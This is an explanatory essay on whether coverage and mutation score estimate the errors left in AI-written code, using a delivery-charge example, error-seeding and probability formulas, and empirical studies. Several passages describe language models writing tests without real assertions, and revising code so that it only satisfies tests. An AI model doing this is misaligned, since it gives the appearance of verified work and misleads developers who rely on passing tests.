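# Coverage and mutation score as estimates of the errors left in AI-written code

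## What coverage and mutation score measure

Line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its conditions that occur. To compute a mutation score, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, and finds the share of copies that fail at least one test. Programmers developed all three measures to judge tests for code written by people. Language models now write much new code, some of which passes its tests but is still wrong. Researchers disagree about whether these measures indicate how many errors remain in AI-written code.

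How well coverage and mutation score estimate the remaining errors matters most when passing the tests is the main check on the code. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reported a survey by the code review company Sonar in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, yet fewer than half said they review it before committing it. According to the software engineer Osmani, developers who work alone increasingly read only the key parts and rely on tests for the rest. Large projects rely on tests too. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) described how the language model Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days, adding about a million lines. Other instances of Claude reviewed the change and Sumner read a good part of it, but the decision to merge was based on the whole existing test suite passing, with over a million assertions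 on each platform. Nineteen known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did) got through, and the team has since fixed them.

### Tests, oracles and coverage

A test suite is a set of tests for one program. Each test runs the program or one of its functions (the code under test) on a chosen input and checks the result against a standard of correctness, which testers call the oracle. Usually the oracle is an assertion, a line that compares the actual result with an expected one. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, contrast real oracles with an ideal "ground truth" that always gives the right answer and that nobody has except in trivial cases. How far a real oracle falls short of this ideal depends on the kind of failure. As Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, a crash is easy to recognise, while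 a wrong answer can be very hard to spot.

Suppose a shop has the following rule. Delivery is free for members and for orders of 50 or more. Any other order pays 5. A negative order total is an error, and the program should report it. A language model receives the rule and writes this function in Python:

```
def delivery(total, member):
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    else:
        return 5
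```

The function has no code to handle negative totals. It passes two tests. One expects a charge of 0 for a non-member's order of 60, and the other expects a charge of 5 for a non-member's order of 10.

The body has three executable lines, not counting the bare `else`. The order of 60 runs two of them and the order of 10 runs the other, so line coverage is 100%. The condition is true for one order and false for the other, so branch coverage is also 100%. The two measures can differ when an `if` has no `else`. If the model had first set the charge to 5 and then changed it to 0 for members and large orders, the order of 60 alone would have run every line, but the condition would never have been false. *Branch coverage measurement*, part of the manual for the widely used Python tool Coverage.py, gives an example with the same structure, which the tool flags as a partial branch.

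What counts as a branch depends on the tool. Coverage.py records jumps from one line to another, so it counts two branches for the delivery condition. JaCoCo, a tool for Java, works on compiled code, where "member or total ≥ 50" becomes two decisions with two outcomes each, making four branches, as JaCoCo developer Hoffmann (2017) explained in *Why isn't short-circuiting taken into account in branch count*. The same two tests would therefore cover only three of the four branches in a Java version of the function, because neither order comes from a member.

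Neither kind of coverage depends on the oracle. Coverage would stay at 100% if someone deleted both assertions or replaced them with a check that the charge is not negative.

### Mutants and the mutation score

Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, does take the oracle into account. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, and a mutation operator is the rule that makes the change. *Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017) describes five operators that researchers usually take as the minimum set. They replace comparisons, logical connectives and arithmetic signs, turn values into absolute values or zero, and insert signs such as a minus or a "not". These operators produce four of the six delivery mutants below. The other two alter a constant, which requires a further operator.

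The table lists the charge each version returns. A test kills a mutant when the test fails on that mutant, which here means the mutant's charge differs from the one in the top row.

| Version | 60, non-member | 10, non-member | 50, non-member | 10, member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ≥ becomes > | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "or" becomes "and" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 becomes 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
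| 5 becomes 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "member" negated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "member" removed | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The original two tests kill four of the six mutants. The mutant with > in place of ≥ survives because no test uses an order of exactly 50, and the one without "member" survives because no test uses a small order from a member. The tests run the line that each of these mutants changes, so line coverage could not have shown that the inputs were missing. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) counts such survivors separately from mutants that no test reaches, because a survivor needs a test that can tell it apart from the original code, while an unreached mutant first needs a test that runs the changed code. With the orders in the last two columns added, the suite kills all six.

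The score is a fraction:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

For the delivery function, the mutation score rises from 4/6, or 67%, to 6/6. The denominator subtracts equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave exactly like the original. For example, a mutant that puts a minus sign in front of the 0 returns −0, which equals 0. Counting it would limit the best possible suite to 6/7, or 86%.

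Equivalent mutants are hard to identify, and no procedure can do it for every program. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. Many researchers leave them in the total, and *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does so on the ground that the proportion is typically negligible. If 4% of mutants are equivalent, a perfect test suite would still score 96%, but if 39% are, it would score at most 61%, and a reader who did not know this would think the suite was poor.

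Other mutants inflate the score because they are redundant. Any test that kills the > mutant also kills the "and" mutant and the one that returns 1, and any test that kills the mutant returning 6 also kills the one with "member" negated. If we count only the three mutants that aren't redundant (> for ≥, 6 for 5, and "member" removed), the original two tests kill only one, so their score drops from 67% to 33%. Papadakis and colleagues consider this inflation a reason to doubt the score's accuracy.

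Studies also differ on what counts as a kill. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a difference in output between the mutant and the original, whether or not an assertion would detect it. The two delivery tests still score 67% on that definition after someone weakens their assertions to "the charge is not negative". They score zero if a kill requires a test to fail, because every mutant returns a charge of 0 or more. A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to its assertion, and *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) uses the term "incidental kill" for a mutant killed by an unexpected exception. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which operators made the mutants and what the researchers counted as a kill.

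### Scores describe tests, and error belongs to the code

With four tests, the delivery function has full line coverage, full branch coverage and a perfect mutation score on the six mutants. But it charges a non-member 5 for an order of −10, when the rule requires an error.

If the shop drops the clause about negative totals, the function becomes correct, but the tests and mutants don't change, so all three scores stay the same. None of them depends on the rule except through the expected values in the tests. Suppose instead that the shop keeps the clause and a programmer repairs the function by adding a check at the top, with one line for the condition and one that raises the error. All four tests still pass, but none runs the line that raises the error, so line coverage falls to four lines in five and branch coverage to three outcomes in four. The correct program now has lower coverage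 than the faulty one. Google (2008) similarly warned on its testing blog that coverage can only describe how tests exercised the code that exists.

Coverage and mutation score describe a test suite in relation to one version of a program. Residual error, the error that remains in code after it has passed its tests, depends on what people wanted the code to do. A single function that passes its tests is either right or wrong. Over many functions, such as all those a model writes for some kind of task, residual error is the probability that a passing function is wrong. Higher scores may well go with lower residual error, since a demanding suite stops more wrong programs than a lax one, but experiments are needed to establish whether they do and how closely.

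### Triggered and detected faults

A different mutation operator from the minimum set, absolute value, could have led a tester to the missing check. Applied to the order total, it makes a mutant that behaves differently from the original only when a non-member's total is −50 or lower, so the tester has to try something like −60 to kill it. The outcome then depends on the result the tester expects. A tester who goes back to the rule will expect an error, so the test will fail on the original function and expose the fault. If the tester instead runs the function and records its output, 5, as the expected result, the test passes and kills the mutant, and the score returns to 100% with the fault still in place.

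Hamidi and colleagues distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output on it differs from the correct program's output. It detects the fault if the oracle also flags that output as wrong. Both testers triggered the delivery fault with their order of −60, but only the one who consulted the rule detected it. For detection, *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) also requires that the test pass on the correct program. An assertion that the charge for −60 should be 0 would fail on both the faulty function and the repaired one, so it does not count as detection under this stricter definition.

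*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) lists four conditions for a test to detect a fault: the test must reach the fault, the fault must change the state of the running program, the change must carry through to the output, and an assertion must reveal it. With the > mutant, an order of 60 from a non-member reaches the comparison but changes nothing, because 60 passes both the original comparison and the mutated one. An order of 50 from a non-member meets all four conditions and makes an assertion fail. An order of 50 from a member runs the same line but never reaches the comparison, because Python stops evaluating an "or" once its left side is true. If the comparison came first, it would give the wrong result, but the "or" would hide the error because the member check is still true. Line coverage records only that the line ran, so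 in theory it is the weakest of the three measures.

Tests can trigger far more faults than they detect. Hamidi and colleagues collected 6,066 faults from programs by five language models, choosing ones that fewer than a quarter of the available tests exposed. Model-written test suites chosen to maximise one of the three scores triggered 32% to 39% of these faults on average but detected about 1% to 2%.

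### Three uses of a score

People use these scores for three purposes, and evidence that supports one of them may do little for another.

One use of these scores is to compare test suites. The four delivery tests are better than the two, and the mutation score ranks them correctly. For this purpose, a score only has to rank suites correctly more often than not. Groce and colleagues illustrate that even a rank correlation of 0.30 between coverage and fault detection would make the suite with higher coverage about twice as likely to be the better one as the worse. They use Kendall's measure, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.30 means 65% of pairs are in the right order and 35% are in the wrong order.

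Another use of these scores is to set a minimum for accepting code. On Google's testing blog, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) gave the company's general guidelines as 60% coverage for "acceptable", 75% for "commendable" and 90% for "exemplary". They were wary of imposing a number from above, since engineers may aim only to meet the target and stop there. Even if nobody knows how many errors get past a minimum score, it can help by making people test code they would otherwise have left untested. The delivery function meets any minimum set on these scores, despite its fault.

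The most ambitious use of coverage and mutation score is to estimate how many errors remain. Groce and colleagues list first among the things testers want to know whether they can stop testing because any remaining defects are few or unlikely to cause trouble. They observe that once every test passes, it is hard to tell whether the suite is too weak or the software is mostly correct. Ranking suites does not settle which is true. Suppose one in four programs that passed suites scoring 60% was wrong, compared with one in five that passed suites scoring 90%. The higher score would be the better sign, but it would not mean that 10% of the errors remain, because the share of passing programs that are wrong also depends on things outside the score, including how often the model's programs were wrong before any test ran.

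## How a score could become an estimate of remaining errors

In the 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM suggested estimating the errors left in a program by planting some on purpose. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits Mills with the idea and compares it to the way wildlife specialists count fish. Someone adds S known errors to a program and hands it to a tester who doesn't know where they are. The tester finds s of the planted errors and n real ones. If the two kinds are equally easy to find, the tester has found the same share of each, so the program began with about n × S ÷ s real errors. Subtracting the n that the tester has already found gives the number left:

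real errors left = n(S − s) ÷ s

Suppose the tester finds 90 of 100 planted errors and 9 real ones. Those 9 are then about 90% of the real errors, so the code had about 10 real errors and about 1 is still unfound.

The estimate is unstable when the counts are small. The Air Force report gives the example of a hypothetical program with 80 real errors and 20 planted ones, in which a tester finds 25 errors. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the method correctly estimates that the program originally had 80 real errors. The estimate drops to 63 if 6 are planted and rises to 105 if 4 are.

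A larger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) compares this to tagging chub in order to count trout, a different fish. The count is right only if trout are as easy to catch as chub. It is also wrong if the fishermen use special bait for chub, just as the estimate of errors is wrong if testers design tests to catch particular planted errors. The Air Force report predicts that the estimate will be too low when some real errors are hard to find, because the tester is in practice sampling only the easy ones.

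For code that passes its tests, n is zero, so the formula gives zero errors left whether the tests found 10 or 90 of the planted errors. The Air Force report's adjusted formula, which adds one to each count, also gives zero, because both formulas scale up the number of real errors found. Mutation testing resembles error seeding with each planted error in its own copy of the program, so a tester whose suite passes still has S and s. Groce and colleagues include mutation testing among coverage measures, and say a great advantage of these measures is that they work even when every test passes. Turning such a score into an estimate of remaining errors requires a different calculation.

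### From a passed test suite to a probability

Take 1,000 programs that a language model has written for some kind of task, and suppose 300 of them are wrong. Tests that catch 90% of wrong programs reject 270 and let 30 through. If the tests never reject a correct program, 730 programs pass, and 30 of those, or 4%, are wrong. In general, if p is the chance that a program was wrong before testing and d is the chance that the tests catch a wrong program, then

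P(wrong | passes) = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the share of all programs that are wrong but pass. The denominator adds the share that are correct, all of which pass. The table gives the chance that a passing program is wrong for a few values of each.

| Tests catch | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of wrong programs (d = 0.9) | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| 40% (d = 0.4) | 6% | 20% | 47% |
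| 2% (d = 0.02) | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Passing tests that catch only 2% of wrong programs barely lowers the chance that a program is wrong. The table also shows that this chance depends heavily on p. A program from an author who is wrong 60% of the time is more likely to be wrong after passing the strongest tests than a program from an author who is wrong 10% of the time after passing the middling tests.

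Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, derived the same formula for software that must be extremely reliable. They objected to colleagues treating d as the chance that a passing program is correct. In their example, only 200 of 10,000 programs are correct, and the tests catch 95% of the faulty ones. The other 490 faulty programs pass along with the 200 correct ones, so a passing program has a 29% chance of being correct, even though one could claim "95% confidence" in it. They also imagined two programs that pass the same few tests, one written by notoriously incompetent developers and the other by the best company in the field. The confidence figure is the same for both, although they don't deserve equal trust.

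Researchers can estimate p for language models on benchmarks. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's error on a task as the probability that a program it generates behaves differently from a correct one. This is one minus pass@1, the usual benchmark score. But benchmarks use a limited set of tests, so any wrong program that passes them counts as correct, and the estimate of p is too low. A team whose tasks differ from the benchmark's also has to guess how much p differs.

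### Putting mutation score in place of d

Mutation score becomes an estimate of remaining error when it replaces d in the formula. The original two tests of the delivery function scored 67%, or 33% without the redundant mutants. If p is 0.3, the chance that a passing program is wrong is 12.5% using the first score and 22% using the second, although the tests are the same. The four tests that killed every mutant give a chance of zero, but the function that passed them still mishandles negative totals.

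The mutation score can stand in for the share of real errors that the tests catch only if real errors are as easy to catch as mutants, the test oracles are correct, and the code has not been fitted to those tests.

d is an average over the wrong programs that a model really writes, while a mutation score is an average over the changes that a tool makes. *Fault-Based Testing* accepts a score below 100% as a statistical estimate only so far as mutants reflect how often each kind of real fault occurs. The chapter calls this assumption implausible and advises testers to aim for 100% of a sample of mutants instead. Bertolino and Strigini thought it reasonable to let small changes stand for the real faults in short procedures. In large, mature systems they expected subtler faults, such as mismatched interfaces or one module disturbing another's data, which are hard to imitate. Two faults can also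 hide each other, so that each alone would cause frequent failures but both together cause few.

Even if mutants were as easy to catch as real errors on average, the variation around that average could differ. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, called it unrealistic to assume one known failure probability for all faulty programs, and used a range of values instead. Suppose a suite has a 99% chance of catching each program in one half of the wrong programs and a 1% chance for each in the other half. Its d is 0.5, which is all the formula needs for that one suite. A second suite of the same kind, with new tests, would catch about 2% of the remaining wrong programs rather than half, because nearly all of them are from the half that is hard to catch.

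The value of d depends on the oracles as well as the inputs, because tests catch a wrong program only if an input triggers an error and an oracle flags it. If the inputs trigger errors in 40% of wrong programs and the oracles flag 5% of those, d is 0.02. With p at 0.3, the chance that a passing program is wrong is then almost 30%, compared with 20% if the oracles were perfect. Hamidi and colleagues measured similar figures, though on faults chosen because they were hard to expose.

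A mutation score that counts any difference in output as a kill doesn't take the oracle into account. The textbook chapter describes a related problem with its example program, which converts line endings between operating systems. A test file with mixed line endings was expected to kill a certain mutant but didn't, because the original program had a fault that made it produce the same wrong output as the mutant. Nobody had noticed the fault, although one of the chapter's authors used the program regularly. Comparing either output with the correct one would have revealed it, but comparing them with each other could not, since they were identical.

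Oracles can also reject correct programs. Bertolino and Strigini set the chance of this at zero because testers normally notice and correct such mistakes. That assumption is less safe when a model writes both the code and the tests and nobody reads them. If the tests catch 40% of wrong programs but also reject 20% of correct ones, fewer correct programs pass, and the share of passing programs that are wrong rises from the 20% in the table to 24%.

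The formula also assumes that each program is tested once and discarded if it fails, but models that write code often get another try. In the example of 1,000 programs, tests with d at 0.9 reject 270. If the model revises each of the 270 until it passes, and half of the revisions remove the error while the other half only satisfy the tests, all 1,000 programs pass. The wrong ones are the 30 that passed at first and 135 of the revised ones, so 16.5% of passing programs are wrong, about four times the share before revision. The suite's mutation score could be the same before and after.

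Bertolino and Strigini avoided this problem by counting only tests run since the last change to the program, and only if none failed. If a test fails, someone fixes the program and the count starts again. They also expected a given kind of test to become less effective as debugging continues, because debugging first removes the faults those tests are most likely to reveal and leaves ones that are harder to find. They therefore advised switching to different inputs.

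### Why a correlation does not supply d

Many studies report a correlation between a score and the faults that test suites detect. A correlation helps to rank suites, but the formula requires d, the share of wrong programs that a suite catches. Suppose suites that score 50%, 70% and 90% catch 1%, 2% and 3% of wrong programs. The correlation is perfect, but if p is 0.3, a program that passes the best of these suites still has a 29% chance of being wrong. Using the 90% score as d would give 4%.

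The correlation may arise only because longer testing tends to cover more code and find more defects. In *Using Simulation for Assessing the Real Impact of Test Coverage*, Briand and Pfahl looked for an effect of coverage beyond this. They used data on 12 programs that different developers had written to one specification. Testing had three phases, each with the same tests for every program, and both coverage and the share of defects found rose from phase to phase. Briand and Pfahl simulated data sets that kept this rise but drew coverage and defects independently of each other within each phase. If coverage itself had an effect, the relationship should have been clearly stronger in the real data than in the simulated data, but the result did not support a causal link. Each program had only 5 to 10 defects, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

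### Models that turn coverage into defects found

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing scale by fitting a curve. Malaiya, Li and colleagues (1994), in *The Relationship Between Test Coverage and Reliability*, started from the observation that easy branches and easy defects turn up early in testing, and hard ones late. They modelled both coverage and the share of defects found as logarithms of the number of tests. Combining the two equations removes the number of tests and leaves

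share of defects found = a₀ ln(1 + a₁(e^(a₂C) − 1))

where C is the coverage and a₀, a₁ and a₂ are constants to fit to the data. In one navigation program, 50% branch coverage corresponded to about 10% of the defects and 84% coverage to about 90%. Someone who took the coverage itself as the share of defects found would therefore have been far too optimistic at 50% and slightly pessimistic at 84%. The 90% depends on a guess, however. Testing had revealed nine defects, and Malaiya and colleagues assumed that one more remained.

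They had no reliable way to set their curve's constants in advance, so they fitted them to the defects that testing had already found. A program that passes every test on its first run provides no such data, and error seeding has the same problem. Malaiya and Denton (1998), in *Estimating the number of residual defects*, also warned that estimates get harder for very reliable software, because the remaining defects can be extremely hard to test for.

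Borrowing the constants from another program is risky too. In the lecture slides *Test Coverage & Defects*, Malaiya (2024) recalled that the researcher who had collected some of the data thought no such model was possible. Independently written versions of the same program had shown different numbers of defects at the same coverage. Malaiya suggests that some versions may have been easier to test or may have been tested more beforehand. That is reasonable, but anyone applying the curve to a new program would first have to know how easy it is to test and how much testing it has already had.

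The estimate also depends on the coverage measure. For a European Space Agency program with 33 known faults, the slides give estimates of 36 faults from block coverage (much the same as line coverage), 44 from branch coverage and 48 from a stricter measure that tracks how values reach conditions. Malaiya recommends the stricter measures. The known faults are only a minimum, so they don't show which estimate was closest. In *Estimating Residual Faults from Code Coverage*, Bishop (2002) developed a separate theory that justifies extending the trend in a straight line, and found good agreement on one program with known faults. Under this theory, a realistic estimate also requires knowing how much of the code no test could reach.

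### The chance of error, the number of defects and the rate of failure

Error seeding and the coverage models estimate the number of defects in a program, while the formula with p and d gives the probability that a program is wrong at all. None of them measures how often the program fails, which users may care about more. The delivery function has one defect, and if one order in 10,000 has a negative total, it fails once in 10,000 orders. Another function with one defect might fail on every second order. Valentin and colleagues make a similar distinction for model-written code, between the probability that a program is wrong anywhere and the probability that it gives a wrong output on a typical input.

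The rate of failure is the easiest of the three to estimate when all tests pass, and estimating it requires neither coverage nor mutants. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the results of random tests with information about the inputs and an assumption, made before testing, about how likely the software is to fail. A program that fails on a fraction f of its inputs passes T random tests with probability (1 − f)^T, so a long run of passes makes a high f unlikely. If every value of f from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before testing, the expected value of f after T passes is 1 ÷ (T + 2). It is still one in six after four passes, and reaching one in 1,000 takes 998.

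A program that rarely fails can still be likely to contain an error. Bertolino and Strigini considered programs that have a 10% chance of being correct and otherwise fail about once in 10,000 runs. Roughly 90% of the programs that pass 1,000 tests are still faulty, because nearly all the faulty ones pass. Such programs would be good enough for many purposes, but not for software that must never fail. Bertolino and Strigini also calculated how someone could be 99% sure that a program making 20 runs a second won't fail in ten years. A 99% chance that the program is correct would be enough, but someone relying on the failure rate would have to show that it is below one in 100 billion runs.

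The calculation from passed tests also requires inputs that resemble real use and are drawn independently. A developer's test suite is usually a small, deliberate selection of ordinary and extreme cases, and a thousand similar tests provide much less evidence than a thousand random ones. The estimated failure rate will also be too low if the oracles miss failures, or if the developer revises the program until it passes and then counts those same tests as evidence.

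## The case that mutation score tracks real faults

If tests catch real faults about as often as they kill mutants, the mutation score is a fair substitute for d, the share of wrong programs that the tests catch. In an early experiment, published in 2005, Andrews, Briand and Labiche saw no practically important difference between the two rates, according to *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014). The experiment used a single C program of about 5,900 lines with 38 real faults. When Namin and Kakarla repeated it on the same program with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation. Supporters of mutation testing therefore rely on larger, later studies and on two hypotheses about why tests that catch artificial faults should also catch real ones.

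### Competent programmers and coupled faults

The competent programmer hypothesis is that people who know their job write programs that are correct or nearly so. The coupling effect is a second hypothesis, that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward named the coupling effect in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) and recommended that programmers use it to save work.

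Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) combined the hypotheses into an argument by elimination in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. If a competent programmer wrote a program, the correct version is either that program or one of its close neighbours. The argument assumes that the program passes every test, and that each neighbour either behaves exactly like it or fails at least one test. The correct version passes every test, so it must behave exactly like the program under test, which is therefore correct too.

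Neighbours can differ from the program in several places at once, so there are far too many to try. The coupling effect makes the method practical, because tests that eliminate the neighbours with one small change should also eliminate the rest. Budd and colleagues proved that this holds for decision tables, simple programs in which each rule lists some conditions and the actions to take when they hold. Each mutant changes one "don't care" entry to "yes" or "no". Tests that use every rule and kill all these mutants also eliminate every other table with the same conditions and actions, provided no two rules specify the same actions. The proof fails without that proviso, and they gave a counterexample: two different tables that agree on a set of tests killing every mutant of the first. There is no such proof for ordinary programs. *Hints on Test Data Selection* treats the coupling effect as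 an empirical principle that nobody can hope to prove.

The argument can fail, as it does for the delivery function. Its four tests kill all six mutants, but the correct program, which has an extra check for negative totals, was not among the neighbouring programs.

The evidence is mixed on whether real faults are small changes to correct code. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) describes two early studies of single projects. One classed about 20% of faults as simple, and the other about 85%. Stein and colleagues took 397 bugs from five Java projects and searched for chains of mutations that would turn the repaired code back into the faulty code. They concluded that programmers write nearly correct code, but that the usual mutation operators cannot reliably recreate real bugs, mainly because none of them adds new method calls or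 blocks of code.

Supporters of mutation testing can accept that mutants may not look like real faults, because their case only requires the same tests to catch both. A test with an order of exactly 50 kills the delivery mutant that replaces ≥ with >. It would also expose a function that wrongly deducts tax before comparing the total with 50, although the two mistakes look nothing alike.

### Faults that developers found and fixed

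Just and colleagues looked for coupling between mutants and 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines. They checked by hand that each fix contained only the repair, and made 230,000 mutants of the repaired code. For each fault they compared two versions of the developers' test suite. The first passed on the faulty code, and the second had one extra or strengthened test that exposed the fault. The first version matches the situation in which an estimate of remaining errors is needed, because its tests pass while the code still contains a fault.

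If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, a suite that catches a real fault should also kill more mutants than one that misses it. The comparison used 480 pairs of suites, with more than one pair for faults that had several exposing tests. The exposing test raised the mutation score in 75% of the pairs, but raised statement coverage, which is much the same as line coverage, in only 46%. Among the 258 pairs where statement coverage stayed the same, the mutation score rose in 59% of them.

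Mutants were coupled to 73% of the real faults, meaning that a test exposing the fault also killed at least one mutant the old suite had missed. But the score often rose only slightly. When coverage stayed the same, the exposing test killed an average of two more mutants. There were about 640 mutants per fault, so two more would raise a typical score by about 0.3 percentage points, which a developer would hardly notice even though the suite now caught a real fault it had missed.

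The other 95 faults were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues judged that stronger or additional operators would have helped with 32 of them, including faults where arguments were swapped or the code searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. They saw no suitable operator for the remaining 63, more than one in six of all the faults. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developer had to rewrite or modify it. Seven came from code that should not have been there, and five from calling a similar but wrong method. Four were numerical errors, such as multiplying two numbers to check whether either was zero, which fails when both are so small that their product rounds to zero.

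To find out whether mutation score predicts detection, Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites with three automatic tools. For 194 faults, some suites caught the fault and others missed it. The correlation between mutation score and detection was mostly moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs it was significantly stronger than the correlation for statement coverage. To control for coverage, they then compared each pair of suites only on mutants that both had reached. The suites that caught the fault still scored significantly higher for 182 of the 194 faults. Depending on the program, a suite that caught a fault had a higher score than one that missed it in 66% to 81% of comparisons.

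That is good evidence for using mutation score to rank test suites, but the suites differed in size, and critics argue that size can explain much of such a correlation. The tools also generated the tests from the repaired code, so the expected values they took from the program's behaviour were correct.

### Scores on the faulty code

A developer checking for remaining errors can only measure the code at hand, faults included. Many experiments instead measure coverage or mutation score on the repaired program and assume that the faulty one would give a similar result. Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues called this the clean program assumption in *An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation* (2017). The assumption fails for the delivery function, because repairing it lowered its coverage.

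*Assessment and Improvement of the Practical Use of Mutation* (Titcheu Chekam, 2019) describes an experiment on 61 real faults in four sets of Unix command-line tools written in C (Make, Grep, Findutils and Coreutils). For each fault, the researchers drew 10,000 test suites at random from a large pool and ran them on the faulty and fixed versions of the program. The difference in scores between the two versions was statistically significant in 60% of cases for statement coverage, 66% for branch coverage and 86% for mutation score. With so many samples, even a trivial difference can be significant, but some of these differences were large. Some faults raised the scores and others lowered them, so researchers could not apply a standard correction.

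Titcheu Chekam and colleagues then compared the measures on the faulty versions alone, using suites of equal size. They included both weak mutation, which requires only that a mutant change the program's internal state, and strong mutation, which requires a change in its output. The table gives the average chance that a suite with one of the highest scores for its size exposed the fault. A suite picked without regard to its score exposed the fault about 50% of the time.

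| Measure | Highest 20% | Highest 10% | Highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 51% | 52% | 54% |
| Branch coverage | 51% | 53% | 55% |
| Weak mutation | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Strong mutation | 55% | 63% | 67% |

Only two of these improvements were statistically significant: strong mutation in the top 10% and top 5% of suites. Below that level, a higher score brought no measurable benefit. The percentages are ranks among suites of the same size, so a team can't treat them as minimum scores of 90% or 95%.

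In the formula for residual error, moving from an average suite to one in the top 5% for strong mutation score would raise d from 0.50 to 0.67. With p at 0.3, the chance that a passing program is wrong would fall from 18% to 12%. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the values of d depend partly on how the experiment was set up. The researchers made sure that the pool held at least five tests exposing each fault, and they used the repaired program as a perfect oracle, whereas a real team would have neither that guarantee nor that oracle.

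The experiment also used a stricter definition of coupling, in which a fault was coupled to a mutant only if every test in the pool that killed the mutant also exposed the fault. This is closer to what a tester needs, since the tester can see the mutant but doesn't know about the fault. By this definition, 53 of the 61 faults were coupled to mutants, compared with 29 to branches and 21 to statements. Mutants had more chances to match each fault because there were about 324,000 of them, but only 54,000 branches and 77,000 statements. A tester can't tell in advance which mutants are coupled to faults, and may have to kill nearly all the mutants to be sure of including the right ones. That may be why the benefit appeared only at the highest scores.

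### High-priority bugs at Google

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) asked in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* whether mutants could have warned Google's developers about serious bugs in time. Google's tool shows surviving mutants during code review. It mutates only lines that the tests already run, and makes at most one mutant per line. Over six years it had generated 14.7 million mutants. Developers who saw them wrote more tests, and tests killed more of the later mutants in files where mutants had appeared more often.

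Petrović and colleagues collected 1,502 bugs that developers had labelled high priority and recently fixed. They generated every mutant their operators could make in the lines each fix affected, almost 400,000 in total. For 1,043 of the bugs, about 70%, at least one mutant survived the existing tests on the faulty code, but the tests accompanying the fix killed it. With mutation testing switched on, a developer might have seen that mutant during review, written a test for it and discovered the bug. Line coverage would have given no such warning, because the existing tests already covered the code.

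Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the other 459 bugs. Stronger or additional operators might have helped with 27. They could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 23, some of which were mistakes in a configuration or a high-level specification. They write that mutation testing can assess "whether an algorithm is correctly implemented but not whether the correct algorithm is implemented". Wrong algorithms were also the largest group of uncoupled faults in the Java programs.

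The 70% figure is the chance that a known bug had a matching mutant. A developer looking at a surviving mutant needs to know the chance that it points to a bug, which could be much lower if most survivors are in correct code. The study also didn't test the mutation score, which Google doesn't calculate. Petrović and colleagues found that in more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none, so one mutant per line is enough to prompt a developer to write a better test. Their results support treating a surviving mutant as a useful warning, but don't show how many bugs to expect at a given score.

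### From human code to AI-written code

In 2026 the main advocates of mutation testing for AI-written code are practitioners. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) put the technique in the "Trial" category of its regular guide, the Technology Radar, in April and raised it to "Adopt" in November. The April entry called mutation testing the "most honest signal" of whether a test suite can detect faults. It argued that coding assistants produce code and tests so quickly that high coverage may come from tests that check almost nothing. Some of these tests have no assertions, or check a mock (a stand-in for part of the program) that is no longer connected to the real code, so they pass whatever the code does and kill few mutants or none.

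*What is Mutation Testing and Why Does it Matter?*, from the documentation for muttest, a mutation testing tool for R, makes a similar argument. It warns that tests written by language models may record the form of a result without checking that it is correct, and recommends using a low mutation score to find where better assertions are needed.

There is evidence that low mutation scores reveal missing assertions. *Mind the Gap* (Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues, 2023) compared coverage and mutation score in 45 popular Java projects and examined 26 files in which the tests covered more than 80% of the code but killed fewer than 20% of the mutants. The tests for 19 of these files lacked assertions. The other seven files were false alarms, caused for instance by mutants that only changed log messages. The same check should work on tests written by a model, because it depends only on whether a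 test fails when the code changes.

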